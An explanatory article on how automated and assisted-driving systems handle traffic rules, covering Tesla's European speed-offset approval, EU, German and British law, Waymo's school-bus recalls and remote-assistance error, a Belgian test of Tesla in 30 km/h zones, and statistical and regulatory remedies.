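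The offset now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to another ifeng report, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives. If RDW is right, the car did not need the extra 40 percentage points to drive well.

Tesla gave up the name Full Self-Driving in Europe as well. According to the RDW notice, the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display and in the manual. Germany had asked for a new name and the 10% maximum in return for its support in the EU vote.

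San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November. Drivers must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. At that speed the car covers 36 m in a second, about the time a driver might need to find and grip the wheel.

Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, and by early December twelve EU countries, including Italy, had done so. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission is preparing a draft decision for the committee's meeting on 15 December. The Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before approval across the EU.

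France, which had been one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so approval now looks likely if Germany keeps to its offer. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

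The vote, in a committee that meets in private, will affect more companies than Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that approval would oblige the Commission to propose matching amendments to the UN regulation. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the exempted technology, including a contextual speed function like Tesla's.

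### Whether the human chooses to speed

InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports Tesla's answer to its critics: the car does the driving, but the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Tesla can make this argument only because the system is driver assistance, with a person in the driver's seat who can take the blame, pay the fine and, in theory, press the brake.

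The best comparison for Tesla is cruise control. A driver who sets it to 60 km/h on a 50 km/h street has chosen to speed, and people hold the driver responsible. EU law applies the same principle to speed-limit equipment. New cars must have equipment that warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the detected limit, but the driver can override it.

An offset gives the driver less control than cruise control does, because the driver sets only a maximum and the software chooses the speed within it. According to Traficom, the car adapts to the situation rather than holding the highest speed the offset allows, and may exceed the limit while doing so. With the old 50% margin, a driver might have set the offset once, for an empty country road, and forgotten about it by the time the car reached a street with a school. Since November, the driver has had to set the offset again after every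 start, and it can add only 10%, which makes speeding with it much closer to a deliberate human choice.

With Contextual Max Speed, the driver only chooses whether the function is on. The software determines when the car exceeds the detected limit and by how much. A driver who objects can brake, but allowing a speed is different from choosing it, especially for someone who doesn't know the limit.

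Tesla's claim is weakest for the American speed profiles. A driver who selects Standard hasn't chosen a specific speed, and an update can change how fast the car drives in that profile. The name *Mad Max* does at least indicate fast driving. A driver who wants to stay at 65 mph can't set that as a limit, and has to intervene whenever the car goes faster.

Drivers don't always feel that they chose the car's speed. Colorado police released a video of a speeding Tesla driver who, as the title of TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* suggests, blamed the software. That excuse doesn't work in law, and it shouldn't, since somebody has to be responsible for supervising the car. But legal responsibility doesn't determine who chose the speed. Drivers also had to enable the rolling stop in the settings, and Tesla still had to remove it.

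The speed margin also weakens driver supervision, the safeguard that Tesla and RDW use to justify the margin. Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk, but the driver may first have to move both hands to a wheel that is already turning. If this takes one second, the car travels 14 m at 50 km/h and 21 m at 75 km/h before the driver has control. ETSC adds in its letter that drivers pay less attention as a system appears more capable, and that the US transport safety board linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes.

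Supervision can work only if the driver notices the speeding. In a Belgian road test, Tesla's FSD sped and tried to pass cyclists illegally, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). A tester watching for violations will catch more of them than a driver on the way home from work.

### Safety cases for cars without a driver

An automated driving system has no supervising driver who could choose to speed, so the rules for these systems make the vehicle and its manufacturer responsible for obeying traffic law. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation on these systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires them to obey traffic rules but leaves those rules to national law, so any tolerance for speeding would have to come from the country where the car drives.

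The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This suits software that can meet far more situations than an official could put in a list of tests. The manufacturer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. For a speed limit, the argument might run like this:

1. The car knows the limit on every road it uses. Evidence: comparisons of its map and sign readings with the real signs.
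2. It never plans to exceed that limit. Evidence: a proof or tests of the software that checks each trajectory.
3. It drives at the speed it planned. Evidence: measurements from a test track.

The weakest step in this argument is that the car knows the correct limit. If the car has the wrong limit for one stretch of road in 1,000, and an average trip covers 50 stretches, about 5% of trips will include at least one wrong limit, however good the proof in the second step is. Some of those limits will be too low and cause only delay. A manufacturer could reduce the risk from limits that are too high by using the lower figure whenever the map and the signs disagree.

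A safety case also has a weakness as a form of regulation, because the company that wants approval writes it. Authorities therefore audit how the manufacturer manages safety and test the vehicle themselves. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems. Monitoring is especially important for speed limits, since a city can change a sign the day after approval.

### The European Union and Germany

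EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is stricter about speed than the rules for driver assistance. The system must drive at safe speeds, respect the speed limits that apply to the vehicle and comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. It must also adapt to the traffic around it and avoid disrupting the flow, but the regulation doesn't make this an exception to the speed limit or allow a percentage margin above it. To get approval under this regulation to run the same car without a supervising driver, Tesla would have to remove the 10% offset.

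Germany has the most detailed rule on breaking traffic law. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, an autonomous vehicle must be able to follow traffic law by itself. If it could continue its journey only by breaking that law, it must enter a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor orders if it would endanger anyone.

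The robotaxi behind the broken-down van must therefore stop and ask for permission to cross the solid line. In effect, the law lets a named person relax the hard constraint in a single case. This is a sensible way to deal with rare obstructions, but a power cut that stopped hundreds of cars at once could overwhelm the supervisors, as one did in San Francisco.

The exception doesn't help a car exceed the speed limit. It applies only when the car could not otherwise continue, and a car can nearly always continue at the limit, even if it arrives later. There also wouldn't be time during a merge to ask a supervisor about going a few km/h faster.

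### Britain's tolerance for occasional violations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

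The Act doesn't require perfect compliance. A robotaxi that misses a new 20 mph sign once in many thousands of miles can still count as travelling legally. An absolute rule would keep even very safe vehicles off the road, because no manufacturer can promise that its sensors will read every sign.

The term "acceptable risk" fits a built-in speed offset much less well. A car designed to drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone commits an infraction whenever the road is clear enough, and the manufacturer knows this in advance. The Act doesn't say how low the risk has to be, though, so much will depend on the safety principles and the decisions made under them. An average rate could also fail to distinguish a thousand brief misreadings from one car that drives past a school at 60 mph.

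Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is also generally immune from prosecution for how such a vehicle drives while it is driving itself. The authorised company is responsible instead, and regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. This largely answers Koopman's objection that a speeding robot faces no ticket or jail sentence. The company also can't use the defence Tesla relies on in Europe, that the driver chose the speed, because its car has no supervising driver.

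## Rules that vehicles were built to follow and broke

Tesla meant its cars to roll through stop signs and exceed speed limits. Automated cars also break rules that their makers wanted them to follow. If one drives past a school bus that has stopped to let children off, there are four likely causes:

- The rule is missing, because nobody wrote it into the software or trained the software to follow it.
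- The software misread the situation, for example by missing the bus's flashing lights.
- The planner had the rule and the facts but ignored the rule, or let another goal outweigh it.
- A human gave the car wrong guidance.

The right fix depends on why the vehicle broke the rule. Engineers can write a missing rule, and they can reduce misreadings with better sensors, maps or perception software. A run-time checker can stop a planner that ignores a rule, but it can't enforce a rule it doesn't have, and it often makes the same misreadings as the planner. If remote workers give wrong answers, the company has to change what the workers see or what they can overrule.

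### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta and reached the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, a stop arm out on its left side and a second arm out at the front. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the left. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

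By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

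Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

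On this account, the fault was mainly in the planner. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so the software had the rule and had detected the bus. It misread only whether the car was blocking anyone, and that mistake would have been harmless if staying stopped for a school bus had ranked above keeping out of the way. Waymo's fix changed this priority.

The explanation comes from Waymo, which is under investigation, so some caution is reasonable. But it fits with the first known case coming a few weeks after the August release, and Waymo seems unlikely to invent an explanation that makes it look bad.

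Obeying the rule here causes little delay. A bus that is letting children off is already stopped, so a car waiting in front of it doesn't hold up anyone on board, and the car's own passengers lose perhaps a minute. The two rules conflict only if another vehicle needs to get through, such as an ambulance coming up behind.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company sent out the fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 5 December it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Austin's count of 19 is higher, perhaps because some incidents brought no citation or had a different cause.

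### Incidents after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought its recent software changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By mid-January, Austin's count of illegal passes had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

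One of the later incidents had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped on a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane in the middle. A Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

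The wrong answer was the immediate cause, but the design relied heavily on that answer. A mistaken "no" could have put a child in front of a moving car, while a mistaken "yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm a "no", or have the car stay put as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. Six weeks before the incident, on 3 December, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car move off near a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

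Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's safety board also reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Comparing the vehicles with human drivers helps in judging the total risk to children, but it is a poor excuse for breaking this rule. People pass buses because they are impatient or distracted, or don't know the law. Software has none of these problems, and a vehicle loses almost nothing by waiting.

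On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

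This doesn't prove that the fix failed, although it looks bad. The period before the fix was much shorter than the period after it. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the next 35 weeks of school, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by about two-thirds.

The fix may also have corrected the original fault while other causes remained. The evidence supports wrong human guidance as the cause of the 12 January incident. The causes of the other later incidents are not public, and finding them is one purpose of the query.

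The absence of citations since March is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is a more useful number. Without it, nobody outside Waymo and the agency can calculate how often the cars break the rule.

### The petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones

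On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs are involved. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries. Granting the petition would lead to a full investigation, but NHTSA has not yet decided whether to do so. Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

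This is still only an allegation. Three videos chosen by someone who wants an investigation can't show how often this happens, though a video can show that a particular car was speeding if it clearly shows the sign, the car's speed and that the zone was active.

Software could plausibly fail in school zones because their limits usually apply only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so it has to determine both what the limit is and whether it is in force. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) tested Tesla's supervised system for 100 days in Australia and reported trouble with time-restricted limits, including those in school zones. Their car ran different software from the robotaxis, so the finding makes the allegation more believable but does not confirm it.

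If the allegation is true, the cause might be that the car's map holds only the ordinary limit, that the cameras miss the flashing lights, or that the network has the right limit but follows faster traffic anyway. Each would need a different recall remedy.

### A Belgian test in 30 km/h zones

More detailed evidence about speeding by Tesla's supervised system comes from Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. It drove a Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026, choosing 30 km/h zones, residential "home zones" with a limit of 20 km/h, and cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists. Carscoops reports that the group set the speed offset to zero, switched off the function that adapts the maximum speed to traffic, and used the Standard profile. The driver therefore hadn't asked the car to speed.

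| Type of road | Tested | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h segments in Brussels | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| 20 km/h home zones | 12 | 5 (42%) |

On the 16 segments where the car broke the 30 km/h limit, its top speed averaged 44 km/h. With the reaction time and braking used in earlier examples, a car travelling at 44 km/h would still be moving at about 42 km/h at the point where a car travelling at 30 km/h would have stopped. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026), cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

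The car displayed too high a speed limit on about 90% of the segments tested. In many cases its screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h sign, but the car then displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

For these segments, the evidence suggests that the software detected the sign but then selected the wrong limit. This is possibly because it treats a zone sign, which covers every street until another sign ends the zone, as if it covered only one stretch of road. A speed filter that used the figure on the screen would have let the car do 44.

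The error also hinders the driver, who is supposed to catch the car's mistakes. A driver who missed the sign and trusted the screen would think the car was driving slowly.

The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, and the test driver had to stop several attempts. The group says the system didn't recognise which rules applied there. The rule may have been missing, or the software may not have understood the sign, and an outside observer can't tell which.

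Johanna.be isn't a neutral test institute. It chose the roads and tested one car with one version of the software, so its results can't be used to estimate the share of all 30 km/h zones in which Teslas speed. But it also reported that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests the group wasn't looking only for faults. Even if it had picked the most difficult streets in Brussels, a car with its offset at zero should have kept to the limit.

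Tesla didn't respond when Reuters asked about the findings, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). In a study released earlier that month, the company had said that cars using the system don't speed excessively and match the traffic around them. A car that matches traffic doing 44 in a 30 zone is still speeding. The Dutch vehicle authority said it would consider the report in its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, called it "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

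### How many clean encounters a claim needs

A single violation disproves the claim that a car always obeys a rule, but showing that violations are rare takes far more evidence.

Suppose a car breaks a rule with probability p each time the rule applies. If the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

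p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record that long would have been less than 5%.

A perfect score on the 29 segments in Brussels would therefore have shown only that the car speeds on fewer than about 10% of such roads. Showing that a car breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten illegal passes a week for a large fleet that met 10,000 stopped school buses in that time.

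With one violation in the record, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so it takes about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. With two violations, it takes about 6,300.

The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any violation, which is the main weakness of counting citations. If school bus cameras and police catch only half of violations, the company needs twice as many encounters.

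Independence is harder to achieve, because a car that stops for the same bus on the same street every morning for a hundred days hasn't been tested a hundred separate times. The total can also hide how few of the encounters were unusual. In Atlanta, the car came from a side street, at a right angle to the bus. If only 1% of encounters are like that, 3,000 clean encounters include about 30 of them, and the bound for this kind of approach is 10%.

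Still, collecting this evidence is much more practical than proving safety from deaths per mile, which Mobileye estimates would take billions of miles. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars, so the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters if each car met about one stopped school bus. A regulator could ask for the number of encounters and violations for each direction of approach.

### What a software update does to old evidence

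Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Their software already had the feature that kept them out of the way of buses, and it hadn't caused them to drive past school buses illegally. Then the August release changed how the software predicted other people's movements, and cars began doing so. The 100 million miles were good evidence of how the earlier software behaved, but they couldn't show that the new version would have this fault.

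Relying on old evidence after an update is risky, even if the update doesn't touch the code for school buses. In the August release, the change that caused the trouble was in a different part of the system. With a single neural network, it is even harder to say that an update leaves one kind of behaviour unchanged, because retraining can change all of it.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean encounters goes back to zero with each release. A large fleet can rebuild it in weeks for common situations, but the next release may arrive before it can do so for rare ones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car meets a police officer directing traffic much less often than it meets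 a stop sign, so reaching 3,000 clean encounters with the same software could take a long time.

Companies can keep some of the old evidence useful by replaying recorded encounters with the new software. This should work well for school buses, because a stopped bus hardly reacts to what the car does, but it works less well for merges, where other drivers respond. Replay is also limited to situations that have already been recorded. Waymo validated its November fix before sending it out, but a remote worker still gave a wrong answer in January.

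Updates also weaken evidence against a system. The Belgian group tested version 14.2.2.6 in July, and a later version may read zone signs correctly. If the system keeps adapting, as the Flemish ministry says, the July test and the tests on which the approval rested should both be given less weight. It therefore makes sense that the UN regulation requires vehicles to be monitored in use.

### Recalls, reports, permits and notices

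In the United States, a recall is the main federal remedy when an automated car breaks rules it was meant to follow. It applies to every affected car in the country, and the company must describe the defect in a public document. That is why the cause of the first school bus incidents is known. NHTSA can also demand information during an investigation. A company that doesn't answer fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million.

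But recalls are slow and fit software poorly. Waymo had already updated every car when it filed the school bus recall, so the recall itself changed nothing on the road. Almost a year passed before NHTSA opened the query into whether the update had worked, and during that time the cars continued to drive at the hours when children were catching buses.

A recall can restrict cars while engineers look for a lasting repair. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive into standing water on faster roads. The interim remedy tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could operate (NHTSA, 2026). Austin had asked for a similar restriction to protect students using school buses, keeping the cars off the road when students travel in the morning and afternoon. Waymo would have lost some rides in one city for a few hours on school days, and its cars would not have passed any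 school buses illegally during those hours. Waymo's refusal was easier to defend in early December, when the fix was new, than in mid-January, after the count had reached 24.

Data reporting is faster but covers less. Under a standing order from 2021, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the child had minor injuries.

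When a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is usually no crash to report. NHTSA learned about the Atlanta incident from the media, and a school district documented the ones in Austin. An order requiring companies to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes, along with the number of encounters, would end regulators' dependence on chance recordings.

Waymo does get ticketed in Texas, where Austin's school district issued it tickets at $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny. Even 24 tickets would total only $7,200, too little to influence a company of Waymo's size, so they are more useful as a record of what happened.

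States have more power over driverless cars that need a permit, because they can restrict the permit without first proving a design defect. California did this in November 2026 when it banned driverless freeway trips. The ban took effect months sooner than a contested recall might have, but such an order applies only in the state that issues it.

California also passed a law in 2024 to address the lack of a driver to ticket in a driverless car. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

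The notice carries no fine, so by itself it costs a company even less than a ticket in Austin. It is useful because the agency that controls the company's permit learns of violations that didn't involve a crash. It is less clear how often police use the notices, and an officer still has to see the violation. The notices will change very little if the department doesn't act on them, but repeated notices about the same mistake would give it grounds to restrict the cars before anyone is hurt.
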